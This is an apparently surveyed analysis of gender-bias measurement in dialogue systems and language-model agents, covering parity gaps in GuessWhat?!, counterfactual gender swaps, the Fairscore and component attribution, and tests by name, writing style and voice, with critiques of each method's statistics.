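To measure the parity gaps, Sicilia and Alikhani built a separate balanced test set for each gender. The women's set has about 3,200 cases, half of them with the female label, and the men's has about 6,400, half with the male label. Only about 1,600 cases have the female label, so at least half of the other 3,200 cases in the men's set must have neither label.

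### What the experiment found

All the figures below are percentages or points out of 100. Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words as a share of all words, and the human ratings give the share of dialogues with correct use of gendered words:

| Measure | Self-play | Mixed with human games | Mixed and downsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 55.9 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Lexical diversity | 10.7 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
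| Unique questions | 14.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Dialogues with a repeated question | 58.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 |
| Parity gap, female | 52.6 | 29.1 | 35.8 |
| Test divergence, female | 28.8 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Parity gap, male | 23.7 | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| Test divergence, male | 33.5 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| Human rating, female | 52 | 68 | 66 |
| Human rating, male | 72 | 64 | 66 |

Mixing in human games cut the female gap by 45% and the male gap by 38%. The human rating for men fell from 72% to 64%, although Sicilia and Alikhani write that mixing improved every measure. Compared with mixing alone, the downsampled program found the object more often, repeated fewer questions and had a slightly higher human rating for men, although they write that downsampling did worse on everything except the male gap.

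Whether mixing alone or downsampling is fairer depends on the measure. Mixing alone produced the smaller female gap, while downsampling almost eliminated the male gap. Human ratings for the two genders were 20 points apart with self-play, 4 points apart with mixing alone, and equal with downsampling.

### The error rates behind the gaps

The published results do not include each group's error rate, but it is possible to estimate them. If the human players never make an error under the consensus labels, the test divergence on a balanced set is the average of the system's two error rates. The parity gap is the difference between them. For self-play on the women's set, rates of 55.1% and 2.5% have an average of 28.8% and a difference of 52.6 points. The same calculation gives:

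| Training | Women's set, higher and lower error rate | Men's set, higher and lower error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 55% and 3% | 45% and 22% |
| Mixed with human games | 42% and 13% | 37% and 22% |
| Mixed and downsampled | 47% and 11% | 32% and 30% |

On the women's set, the higher rate is almost certainly the one for dialogues about women. Otherwise the self-play program would be writing "she" or "woman" in 55% of the other dialogues while hardly ever leaving such a word out of the dialogues about women.

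On that reading, mixing in human games reduced omissions for women from 55% to 42% but raised the wrong use of female words elsewhere from about 3% to 13%. Only a little over half of the fall in the gap came from describing women better, and the rest came from more errors in the comparison group. Mixing narrowed the men's gap in a better way, lowering the higher rate and barely changing the lower one. With downsampling, one rate fell 13 points and the other rose 8.

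These estimates are approximate because the players make some errors when judged against the labels. When only some players use a female word for a woman, the label is 0, so the female word counts as a mistake even though it is correct. Each estimated rate could be wrong by up to half the share of such dialogues in the comparison group.

The same pictures affect the theory. Sicilia and Alikhani prove that the consensus label makes the human dialogues satisfy both premises, but they assume that the label is identical to the word use in each dialogue. This is false when players disagree. Even when it is true, the premises hold only because of how the label is defined.

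### Whether the results support the theory

A smaller parity gap is good for women who use the system, whatever caused it. But the results are weaker evidence for the proposed explanation that the system became fairer by imitating people more closely. With mixing, test divergence for women fell by only 1.6 points, which is within sampling error. With downsampling, their test divergence was no lower than with self-play, although the parity gap was a third smaller.

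Sicilia and Alikhani point out that every parity gap in their results is below twice the test divergence. Theorem 3.1 guarantees this when its conditions hold, so the agreement does not test the theory. The limit is also loose in most cases. For the downsampled program on the men's set, the limit is 61.4 points and the measured gap is 2.3.

Theorem 3.2 depends on test divergence in the original, skewed corpus, which can behave differently from divergence on a balanced test set. If women make up one-twelfth of the corpus, the estimated error rates for women and others imply a divergence of about 0.07 with self-play and 0.15 with mixing. By this rough calculation, the program with mixing was fairer but imitated the skewed corpus less accurately, because it made more errors in the much larger comparison group. Theorem 3.2 would then not have predicted the improvement in the female gap.

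The results are also uncertain because each gap comes from a single training run and the human ratings cover few dialogues. If each percentage represents 50 judgements, the 16-point rise from 52% to 68% has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so chance could explain it.

The point at which training stops may also matter. The gender gaps come from the last of the 100 self-play passes, but Sicilia and Alikhani's 2022 study also reported results from the pass with the best accuracy on held-out games. At that pass, self-play repeated a question in 55.9% of dialogues and the mixed version in 53.6%, a much smaller difference than at the end of training. Self-play also had slightly more unique questions, at 13.5% against 13.1%. Developers who stop at the best pass might therefore gain less from mixing, though neither study reports the gender gaps at that point.

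### Discarding data to balance it

Sicilia and Alikhani attribute the downsampled program's larger female gap to lost data. If downsampling keeps a share α of the dialogues, the square-root term in Theorem 3.2 grows by a factor of 1/√α. Keeping a sixth of the data makes the term about 2.4 times as large.

This does not show that downsampling is worse, because training on the full corpus also raises the limit. Going from a skewed corpus to a balanced goal multiplies the whole limit by 1/(2β). In the simplest case, downsampling keeps all of the rarer group and an equal number of the others, so α = 2β. If β is 0.1, downsampling multiplies the sampling term by about 2.2, while using the full corpus multiplies everything by 5. Sicilia and Alikhani acknowledge this comparison in an appendix. They argue that downsampling has further drawbacks, such as having to estimate β and balance several groups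 at once, but they leave the formal comparison to future work, so the idea that downsampling should do worse is still a conjecture.

The experiment cannot answer the question either, because downsampling changed both the balance of the human games and their number. A fourth program trained with a random sixth of the games, without balancing, would have separated the two effects. The balancing also does not match the test, because it makes men and women equally common, while the parity gap compares women with everyone and everything else.

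Unbalanced data can be edited instead of discarded. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped pronouns in documents about stereotyped professions. Their larger model, with about a billion parameters, started with more gender bias than the smaller one and improved more. Swapping pronouns suits text in which nothing else shows the person's gender. In GuessWhat?!, replacing "he" with "she" without changing the photograph would make the dialogue contradict it and teach the program to call men "she".

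### Later evidence

No later study appears to have tested either theorem directly. The GuessWhat?! results date from 2023 and come from a small model that learned language from a single corpus, whereas today's agents are built on large language models that have already learned about gender from far more text. The theorems apply to models of any size, but the gaps measured in GuessWhat?! may not hold for these larger models.

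More recent research suggests that balanced counts may not be enough. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they hold that job in the United States. Matching the share of women in the training data to this target does not work, and the paper reports that no training method yet does. This problem is harder than the one in GuessWhat?!, because an image generator has to invent a person's gender, while a dialogue system can often find it in the context. But the result still shows that developers cannot yet calculate a model's behaviour from the proportions in its training data.

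Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found evidence that training on machine-made text can widen a gender gap. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, for five rounds. After each round, they asked it to choose between two professions for real biographies and compared its accuracy on men and women within each profession. They combined the differences into one gap, which was 13.18 after training on the human-written text.

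In one method, the model continued the opening words of human biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. Proskurina and colleagues either kept training the same model or restarted from an earlier version each round:

| How the model wrote and trained | Gap after five rounds | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Continued human openings, same model | 19.38 | 77.4% |
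| Wrote from examples, same model | 13.45 | 71.7% |
| Continued human openings, restarted | 17.92 | 78.0% |
| Wrote from examples, restarted | 18.90 | 81.8% |

The gap in the second row had reached 18.82 after two rounds. It then shrank while accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.7%, so its small size is not a sign of recovery.

These results support the concern that a model can strengthen its own gender patterns when it learns from its own text. Proskurina and colleagues cite studies in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced the general loss of quality. They did not test whether adding human biographies would also keep the gender gap from growing.

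## Swapping gendered words and tracing the difference to a component

The GuessWhat?! experiments compare dialogues about different pictures, so more than gender varies between them. A counterfactual swap test changes only the gender cue in an input and compares the two outputs. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a strict version of this test, in which a model is fair only if its output is the same for every pair of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute.

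Swaps can reveal unequal treatment that a parity gap hides. Suppose a researcher rewrites two requests about men to be about women, then scores the helpfulness of the replies to all four requests from 0 to 1. After the swap, one score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The average is 0.6 for both genders, so the parity gap is zero, but the mean absolute change is 0.2. The mean absolute change does not show which gender got worse replies, so the researcher also needs the signed average.

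A swap also tests only the cue it changes, so a system that treats "mom" and "dad" alike could still treat "Jane" and "John" differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses.

### Random variation and rewording

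Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose an agent completes a booking in 75% of attempts, whatever the customer's gender. Two attempts then have different outcomes 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). A researcher who runs the original and swapped versions of each request once would find a flip rate (the share of requests whose outcome changes after the swap) of about 37.5%, even though gender had no effect. To measure this random variation, researchers rerun the same input and count how often the outcome changes.

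Even with this baseline, flip rates can make a large bias look small. Suppose the agent succeeds in 85% of attempts when a request is about a man and 65% when the same request is about a woman. The swap changes the outcome in 39.5% of pairs, and rerunning the same input changes it in 35.5% on average. The excess is 4 percentage points, although the success rates differ by 20. For independent attempts at one task, the excess equals the square of the difference in success rates (here, 0.2² = 0.04). Comparing the success rates directly would show the bias much more clearly.

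The baseline must also compare the same number of versions as the test, because the gap that chance produces between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of versions. With three versions, this gap is about 1.5 times as large as the difference between two runs, and with six, about 2.25 times. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs and mistook the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias.

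Developers can remove most random variation by having a model always pick the most likely word, but its output may still change with any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer to 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

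Another experiment changed the patient's gender or the writing style in descriptions of medical cases. In 14 of 24 comparisons, these edits changed the answers more than rerunning the same text did, but in 12 of those 14 they changed the answers no more than rewording did. For a fair comparison, the rewording has to alter about as much text as the swap does. On one question, about whether patients could manage their condition at home, the share of answers that flipped rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%.

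Gender swaps and rewording can produce similar flip rates even when a model is biased, because a gender swap may push answers consistently in one direction while rewording pushes them both ways. Yang and colleagues also asked the model Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by nearly 40%. But the gender swap's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than rewording's, because the model was usually too confident for its final answer to change.

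### Early swaps in open-domain chat

Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020), in *Does Gender Matter?*, ran one of the first large swap tests on dialogue systems. They studied open-domain chat rather than tasks, using two models trained on about 2.5 million exchanges from Twitter. The generative model wrote each reply word by word, and the retrieval model chose one from 500,000 existing messages. Liu and colleagues took messages containing words such as "he", "dad" or "hero" and replaced them with "she", "mom" or "heroine", or the reverse. They gave each model 300,000 pairs and measured the replies:

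| Measure | Generative, male words | Generative, female words | Retrieval, male words | Retrieval, female words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.6% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 137.8 | 146.6 |

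Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for career words in the generative model. Both models also gave more varied replies to messages with male words.

Liu and colleagues conclude that dialogue systems talk to women in a less friendly way, but most of the words they swap, such as "mom" and "dad", refer to people being talked about, not to users. In their example, they change "he has a really cute laugh" to "she has a really cute laugh", and the retrieval model's reply describes her as "kinda evil".

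The test also resembles a parity gap because it compares averages. Liu and colleagues call a model fair if its average score is the same for both versions of the messages, so opposite changes in individual pairs cancel out. Averaging over 300,000 pairs removes most random variation, but it can miss unequal treatment of particular requests.

Adding gender-swapped copies of the training conversations reduced the generative model's difference in offensive replies from 3.3 to 1.5 percentage points. A second method pushed the model's internal representations of paired words, such as "he" and "she", closer together during training. This removed every reported difference, and 22.98% of replies were offensive in both versions. The model had apparently stopped distinguishing the paired words. That may be acceptable in small talk, but a booking system with the same defect could not act on a request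 for a female doctor.

### Rewriting a whole dialogue

Swapping words from a list often produces bad grammar, because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his". Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, give the example of a woman who "bent over to kiss her friends cheek". One existing tool changed this to "kiss him friends cheek", and another left the sentence unchanged.

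They therefore trained a model to do the rewriting. They first paid 524 online workers to rewrite short passages, which produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten text. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, and the rest changed race or age. They then trained BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters, to produce similar rewrites. The model receives a passage, a word to change and the new gender, and has to adjust every other reference to the same person. For example, it turned a passage about Queen Victoria and her mother into one about King Victor and his mother, without changing the mother's gender. On a test set, its output differed from the human version by 5.2 words, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the two older tools.

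Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their category "non-binary or underspecified" combines non-binary people with people whose gender is unspecified, because "they" can refer to either. If "she" becomes "they" and the system's reply changes, the cause could be the lost information rather than a bias against non-binary people.

Word lists are still in use, for example in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which handles "her" with rules about the neighbouring words. It becomes "him" after "gave" and "his" in most other places. The rules run quickly and always give the same result, whereas a language model might introduce other demographic changes while rewriting. But unlike a language model, the rules cannot handle names or work out which person a pronoun refers to.

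### The Fairscore

Su and colleagues used Qian and colleagues' rewriting model to test task-oriented systems. They found a gendered word in a dialogue, randomly chose a new gender and rewrote every turn to match. For example, if "mom" becomes "dad" in the request, a later "her" in the system's reply has to become "him". They made the same change in the dialogue states, which record what the user has asked for, and in the database results.

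They then compare the system's reply with the one in the corpus, which serves as the reference answer. BLEU, a score from 0 to 1, measures how many words and short phrases the two have in common and penalises replies that are too short. The Fairscore is the relative change in BLEU after the swap:

Fairscore = |BLEU(original) − BLEU(swapped)| / BLEU(original)

The swapped reply has its own reference answer, rewritten in the same way. A Fairscore of zero means both replies match their reference answers equally well, and a higher score means more bias. If a swap lowers BLEU from 0.160 to 0.140, the Fairscore is 0.020 / 0.160, or 0.125.

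The name "fairscore" comes from Qian and colleagues, who used it for a flip rate, the share of a classifier's decisions that change after a rewrite. A fairscore of 0.05 in their paper means that one decision in 20 changed, whereas in Su and colleagues' paper it means that BLEU changed by 5%.

Su and colleagues trained GPT-2, BART and T5, three language models from 2019, on two corpora. Google SGD has more than 20,000 conversations with a virtual assistant, and Taskmaster-2 has 17,289 spoken conversations between two people about tasks such as choosing restaurants and booking flights. Before any swaps, the models performed as follows:

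| Model | Corpus | Request fully understood | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Google SGD | 79.2% | 0.160 |
| BART | Google SGD | 82.2% | 0.188 |
| T5 | Google SGD | 80.6% | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 | Taskmaster-2 | 58.9% | 0.219 |
| BART | Taskmaster-2 | 62.1% | 0.234 |
| T5 | Taskmaster-2 | 59.5% | 0.239 |

"Request fully understood" is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which the model records every detail of the user's request correctly.

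The Fairscore is relative, so the same fall in BLEU produces a larger score when the starting BLEU is lower. A fall of 0.020 gives a score of 0.125 for GPT-2 on Google SGD and 0.084 for T5 on Taskmaster-2.

### Attributing the change to a component

A Fairscore for the whole system does not show whether the API call model or the response generation model caused the difference. Su and colleagues separate their contributions by correcting one part of the system at a time and measuring how far the Fairscore falls. They illustrate the method with invented numbers:

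| Step | What the response generation model receives | Fairscore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The swapped request, the system's own API call and whatever the database returns | 0.23 |
| 2 | The same, but with database results that match the swapped request | 0.18 |
| 3 | The same, but with a corrected API call too | 0.14 |

The first fall, of 0.05, comes from database mismatches. Su and colleagues do not count it as bias because, without access to the original databases, they could not tell whether a real one would have contained a suitable record. In step 3, they take the system's API call for the original request and change only the gender in it. The fall of 0.04 comes from the API call model. The remaining 0.14 comes from the response generation model, because everything it receives now matches the original apart from gender.

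The method is useful because it tests causes directly, by repairing a component and running the system again. But the response generation model's share is the difference left at the end, so it also includes rewriting errors and the model's sensitivity to any change in wording. Su and colleagues repeated the rewriting three times and averaged the results, but they report no baseline from identical or reworded requests. If rewording alone produced a Fairscore of 0.10, most of the 0.14 would be unrelated to gender.

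A component's contribution can also be negative, as it was in a few cases on Taskmaster-2. Sometimes bias in the API call did not affect the reply, but correcting the call made the reply worse. The components therefore interact, and their contributions depend partly on the order of the corrections.

### Findings

The response generation model contributed more bias than the API call model in most cases on Google SGD, but the API call model contributed more on Taskmaster-2. The abstract's claim that bias usually comes from response generation therefore fits only Google SGD.

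The models' general accuracy may explain part of this contrast. Their interpretation of requests was fully correct in about 80% of turns on Google SGD but only about 60% on Taskmaster-2. An API call model that makes more mistakes is more likely to get only one version of a request wrong, even if its mistakes have nothing to do with gender. A rewording baseline would have helped separate this general unreliability from bias.

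Gender swaps produced lower Fairscores than race swaps on both corpora. Su and colleagues suggest that the models handled gendered words better because they had seen more of them in training. However, some race swaps changed the task. In one example, a request for American food became one for Hispanic food, and the system recommended a Mexican restaurant instead of an American one. Both replies were helpful, but the new restaurant's name could reduce the overlap with the reference answer. The higher scores for race may therefore partly reflect reasonable differences between replies.

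BART usually had the lowest Fairscores. T5 had higher Fairscores than GPT-2 even though T5's replies were closer to the reference answers, so better performance did not guarantee less bias.

The earlier finding that extra training on skewed corpora did not increase bias comes from two comparisons. Su and colleagues trained some models on several other task-oriented corpora first, and others on Google SGD and Taskmaster-2 in either order. The finding is weak evidence that such corpora are harmless, because the Fairscore may not detect the harm. Writing "he" about a woman in an otherwise correct reply would reduce word overlap only slightly.

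Fairscores were mostly higher for swaps between female and non-binary words than for other pairs, and were also higher when the original word was male. Su and colleagues attribute the first result to the rarity of both groups in the training data. The rewriting could also explain it, since changing "she" to "they" can make a sentence ambiguous, and changing "they" to "she" adds information.

### What the Fairscore misses

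Like the parity gap, the Fairscore gives the size of a change but not its direction. If BLEU rose from 0.160 to 0.180 after a swap from male to female, the Fairscore would again be 0.125, even though the replies about women would be closer to the reference answers. Researchers could fix this by reporting the signed change for each direction of the swap.

Word overlap is also a poor measure of helpfulness. Suppose the reference answer is "I booked a table for your mom at 7 pm." A system that writes "I booked a table for your mom at 8 pm" matches nearly every word but makes the wrong booking. A system that writes "All done, she has a reservation for seven" shares few words with the reference but does what the user wanted.

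Su and colleagues took the idea of comparing helpfulness from *Are Akpans Trick or Treat* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2022), in which three workers judged each reply. A reply counted as helpful only if it was relevant and coherent, moved the task forward and gave specific information. The workers' agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. These judgements would cost more than calculating BLEU, but they would catch the booking at the wrong time if the workers knew what the user had asked for.

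The earlier psychiatrist example shows how a fairness score can miss a failure that affects both versions of a request. Su and colleagues count the missing result for a male psychiatrist as bias, judging it against the reply to the request for a woman. But that reply was probably wrong too, because it offered Charles Dennis Barton, Jr. The system could not have searched for a woman even if the API call had included the word, because the database record has fields for address, city, phone number, name and type of provider but none for gender.

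A system could lower its Fairscore by ignoring the gender specified in both requests. If it recommended the same psychiatrist each time, the two replies would match their references about equally well, but one user would get a doctor of the wrong gender. A useful test would check each reply against the user's request before comparing the replies.

Some swaps change what a good answer is. If a town has four female psychiatrists and one male one, an accurate system will offer fewer appointments to a user who asks for a man. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of how language models prioritise emergency patients, left 22 patient descriptions out of its swaps because the conditions were specific to one sex, such as pregnancy or prostate complaints. Researchers testing a booking system could separate requests where gender should make no difference, such as finding a film for a parent, from those where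 it should.

Because the database is simulated, the test misses another source of unequal service. Su and colleagues built the database from records in the corpora and rewrote the entries to fit the swapped requests, so a suitable record always exists. This isolates the effect of the language models, but a real directory might list few women or omit doctors' genders. Users who want a female doctor would then get worse service even from a system with a Fairscore of zero.

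GPT-2, BART and T5 wrote API calls in a fixed format and often misunderstood requests that current models handle easily, so the size and location of their biases are little help in predicting those of current agents. The idea of repairing one component at a time still applies because today's agents also turn a request into tool calls and then write a reply.

### Component tests of current agents

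Researchers have begun to use different methods to look for the source of unequal results inside agents. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) studied agents that answer multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model chooses among tools that classify an image, outline parts of it or draft a report, and then writes the answer. The researchers compared patient groups on three things: accuracy on questions where the agent used a particular tool, the order in which it used the tools, and features of its final answer such as hedging words.

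Measuring accuracy separately for each tool revealed gaps that overall accuracy did not. With the language model Qwen3-VL, for example, overall accuracy for men and women differed by 3.2 percentage points on one set of questions. On questions where an agent used the tool that outlines parts of the image, the gap between patient groups reached 50 points. That figure may come from a small number of questions, and small samples tend to exaggerate the absolute size of a gap. Xu and colleagues also compared different patients instead of swapping the gender of the same patient. Men's and women's X-rays can differ in ways that justify different tools, so the results show where to look for bias more than what caused it.

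*AgentFairBench* defines a test closer to Su and colleagues' method. The researcher replays a recorded run, changes only the demographic cue that enters one component and measures how that component's output changes. But Morla and colleagues did not calculate separate results for each component, and their models only output whether to request more information, without running any tools. Their results, from 7,909 decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients, therefore measure only the effect on whole decisions. Names had a small effect in hiring, where those suggesting white men received the lowest scores.

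No published study appears to have applied swaps and step-by-step repair to a current agent that runs real tools. The software for such a test largely exists, because benchmarks such as τ-bench already compare the final database with the correct one. A researcher could run each booking task many times in its original, gender-swapped and reworded forms, and compare the success rates. If the swapped version failed more often than the other two, the researcher could replace its first tool call with the correct one and rerun the rest of the conversation. If the success rate then recovered, that would point to the tool call as the source of the difference; if it didn't, that would point to a later step.

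## Differences in service and ratings by name, writing style and voice

Most of the swaps described so far changed the gender of someone the user mentioned, such as a mother who will watch a film. Other tests vary the user's name, writing style or voice, or the name of a human agent whose call a model grades.

### Names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) defines "first-person fairness" as fair treatment of the person using a chatbot. Third-person fairness concerns people, such as job applicants, whom the system judges on someone else's behalf.

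Researchers tested six OpenAI models. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from an earlier chat, so the researchers took the first message of a real chat, replaced the stored name with a typically female or male one, and generated new replies. They did not replay whole chats, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next.

A language model compared the replies, partly to keep private conversations from human readers. It rated qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and checked for harmful stereotypes. Advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor would be one example. Because replies vary at random, some pairs of replies fit a stereotype by chance and others reverse it, so the researchers subtracted the share of reversed pairs from the share of stereotyped ones. If 2.0% of pairs fit a stereotype and 1.9% reverse one, the net rate is 0.1%.

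Across millions of chats, Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant gender differences in response quality. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for random English messages but higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models averaged below 1% on every task. The language model's judgements of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with those of human raters, which supports these figures.

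Later stages of training seem to have removed much of the bias. Before reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give preferred replies, GPT-4o mini answered the message "What is 44:4" with a remark about infants for a user named Melissa and one about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. The finished model told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across four models and several tasks, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this training.

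Small changes in wording can hide or reveal an effect of names. One user asked for "5" projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects depended on which of two names was stored. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix became the same for both names. A few test messages could therefore easily give the wrong impression of a model.

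The results are fairly reassuring about first replies from models of 2024 and earlier, but they provide little evidence about whether chatbots complete tasks equally well for women and men. A chatbot could give Mary and John equally clear first replies about changing a flight and still fail Mary more often later, when it has to call the right tools. The test also uses the same message for each name, so it cannot detect unequal treatment based on differences in how women and men write.

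### Writing style

Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested writing style directly in *It's How You Ask*. They drew on language research that associates women with hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" rather than "I". These are average differences, and many men write this way too.

Researchers took 427 real chatbot requests (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in a style associated with women and in one associated with men. For example, one request became "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" in the style associated with men and "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team" in the style associated with women. The researchers then compared the replies from four models released in 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral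 7B and a small version of Llama 3.

For emails, all four models used shorter words when the request was in the women-associated style, and their replies were generally easier to read. Job applications showed a similar pattern, except that Mistral's replies barely differed between styles. Resignation letters showed few significant differences, but 27 requests are too few to rule differences out. The paper's abstract also describes the replies as shorter, but the difference in word count appears to have been significant only for GPT-4's emails.

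A follow-up experiment compared the effects of style and names. The researchers told GPT-4 to sign each document with a common woman's or man's name:

| GPT-4's replies | Women's style, woman's name | Women's style, man's name | Men's style, woman's name | Men's style, man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails: words | 193 | 210 | 212 | 212 |
| Emails: reading ease | 52.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
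| Emails: school grade | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Job applications: words | 281 | 287 | 285 | 283 |
| Job applications: reading ease | 34.2 | 34.4 | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| Job applications: school grade | 13.4 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

Reading ease is a score, usually between 0 and 100, that rises as sentences and words get shorter. The school grade estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs. Names had no significant effect on any measure. Style had a significant effect on reading ease and school grade for emails and job applications, but not on length. The effects of style in this experiment amount to less than half a school grade, though Van Koevering and Field call them large.

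The name test also differs from OpenAI's. It used a name at the bottom of a letter, which is part of the requested document, whereas OpenAI tested the name ChatGPT stores to identify the user in every chat. Both tests found little effect, but neither can replace the other.

### Copying the user's style

Van Koevering and Field conclude that the differences in GPT-4's replies cannot be explained by the model copying the style of the request. They used each property of a request, such as its reading ease, to predict the same property of the reply. The request explained at most 34% of the variation between replies, and only 8% for the reading ease of emails. They also counted hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives in the replies. These counts explained between 0.6% and 34% of the variation, depending on the measure and type of document.

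These percentages do not support that conclusion, because most variation between replies comes from differences between tasks. If the reading ease of emails has a standard deviation of 12 points and style shifts it by 2, style explains less than 1% of the variation. A property of the request that explains 8% could therefore account for the whole shift. A better check would adjust for the request's reading ease and see whether the two styles still produced different replies.

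Politeness is better evidence that the systems don't simply copy the user's style. Requests in the style associated with women contained 7 to 60 times as much polite wording, but replies to the two styles were about equally polite.

The rewriting changed more than style. In the three examples printed in full in the paper, the women-associated version is roughly two to four times as long as the men-associated one. Longer requests tended to get shorter replies, so length may explain some of the difference in GPT-4's emails. The instructions for the women-associated style also called for more pronouns, including "she" and "her". One rewritten request refers to a sailing instructor as "her", although the original does not mention the instructor's gender. Some of the apparent effect of style could therefore come from explicit gender cues.

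The women-associated rewrites were also less natural. Three people rated how realistic the requests were, from 1 to 5. Real requests averaged 4.37, men-associated rewrites 4.33 and women-associated rewrites 3.35. One women-associated rewrite begins "I was just thinking, maybe we could work together to sort of polish up" a cover letter. Few users write like this, so the experiment probably exaggerates the difference between women's and men's requests.

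The effect on women as a group also depends on how often they use each feature. Hedges appear in 5.1% of full-sentence requests in WildChat, the source of the original requests. If women and men sent equal numbers of requests and women hedged twice as often, 6.8% of women's requests and 3.4% of men's would contain a hedge. Even if hedging noticeably affected replies, the average reply to women would then change very little, though the effect could matter to someone who hedges in every message.

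### Whether a plainer reply is a worse one

Readability formulas do not measure quality. A plain email about a meeting may be better than a formal one, and an applicant loses nothing by writing "use" instead of "utilise". A plainer reply is worse if it leaves out information or makes the user seem less capable to the document's recipient.

Van Koevering and Field made a preliminary check of this second possibility. They showed GPT-4 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters, and asked how the writers came across:

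| Which writer seems more... | Women-associated request | Men-associated request | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 11 | 25 | 67 |
| Senior | 34 | 45 | 26 |
| Smart | 13 | 28 | 64 |
| Powerful | 34 | 39 | 32 |

Most comparisons of competence and intelligence were ties, but the rest favoured the men-associated requests by about two to one. Two answers about competence were unusable. The results are some reason for concern, although GPT-4 was judging its own writing and an employer might disagree. A stronger test would ask recruiters which applicants they would interview.

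The measures also cover the whole reply, including any remarks to the user. In the earlier example, the model starts its reply to "Let's compose an email together" by saying it would be happy to help, while the other reply goes straight to the email. A friendly introduction could make a reply less formal without changing the draft. For a fair comparison, researchers would score the draft alone.

When someone asks a model for a letter, the letter's style should suit its recipient. Van Koevering and Field propose training models to write for a document's audience rather than respond to the style of the request. Users could instead have another program rewrite their requests, but this would put the burden on people whose usual style gets worse results.

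### Whether the model infers gender from style

A model could respond to hedges without treating the writer as a woman. To investigate, Van Koevering and Field trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers the small Llama model produces internally as it reads a request. The probes identified the request's style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Both were most accurate at the fifth of the model's 28 layers.

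According to the paper's abstract, this suggests that style and explicit gender cues may work through a shared mechanism. But according to the paper's analysis, the model represents the two largely independently within that layer. A probe can also identify style by detecting words such as "maybe". The results therefore do not show that Llama inferred the user's gender. Unequal treatment would still matter without such an inference, because women could get worse service for writing in ways that are more common among women.

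This experiment was also very different from handling a booking or a refund, because each model wrote one document and did not have to look anything up or carry out an action. Hedging might have more effect when an agent has to decide whether "maybe we could cancel the order" is an instruction.

### Spoken requests for decisions

A voice gives a model cues to gender even when the words contain none. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that take spoken input and reply in speech. GPT-4o wrote short requests, such as one in which a job candidate describes relevant skills and one or two weaknesses. Speech software then produced each request in male and female voices.

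For decisions about awards, interviews and work assignments, the researchers calculated a group unfairness score. For two genders, this is the average absolute difference in the probability of a positive decision. If a model gives one yes-or-no answer to each voice, the score equals the flip rate:

| Model | Awards | Interviews | Assignments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.147 | 0.205 | 0.164 | 0.172 |
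| GLM-4-Voice | 0.213 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.195 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.129 | 0.089 | 0.117 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.188 | 0.169 | 0.110 | 0.156 |

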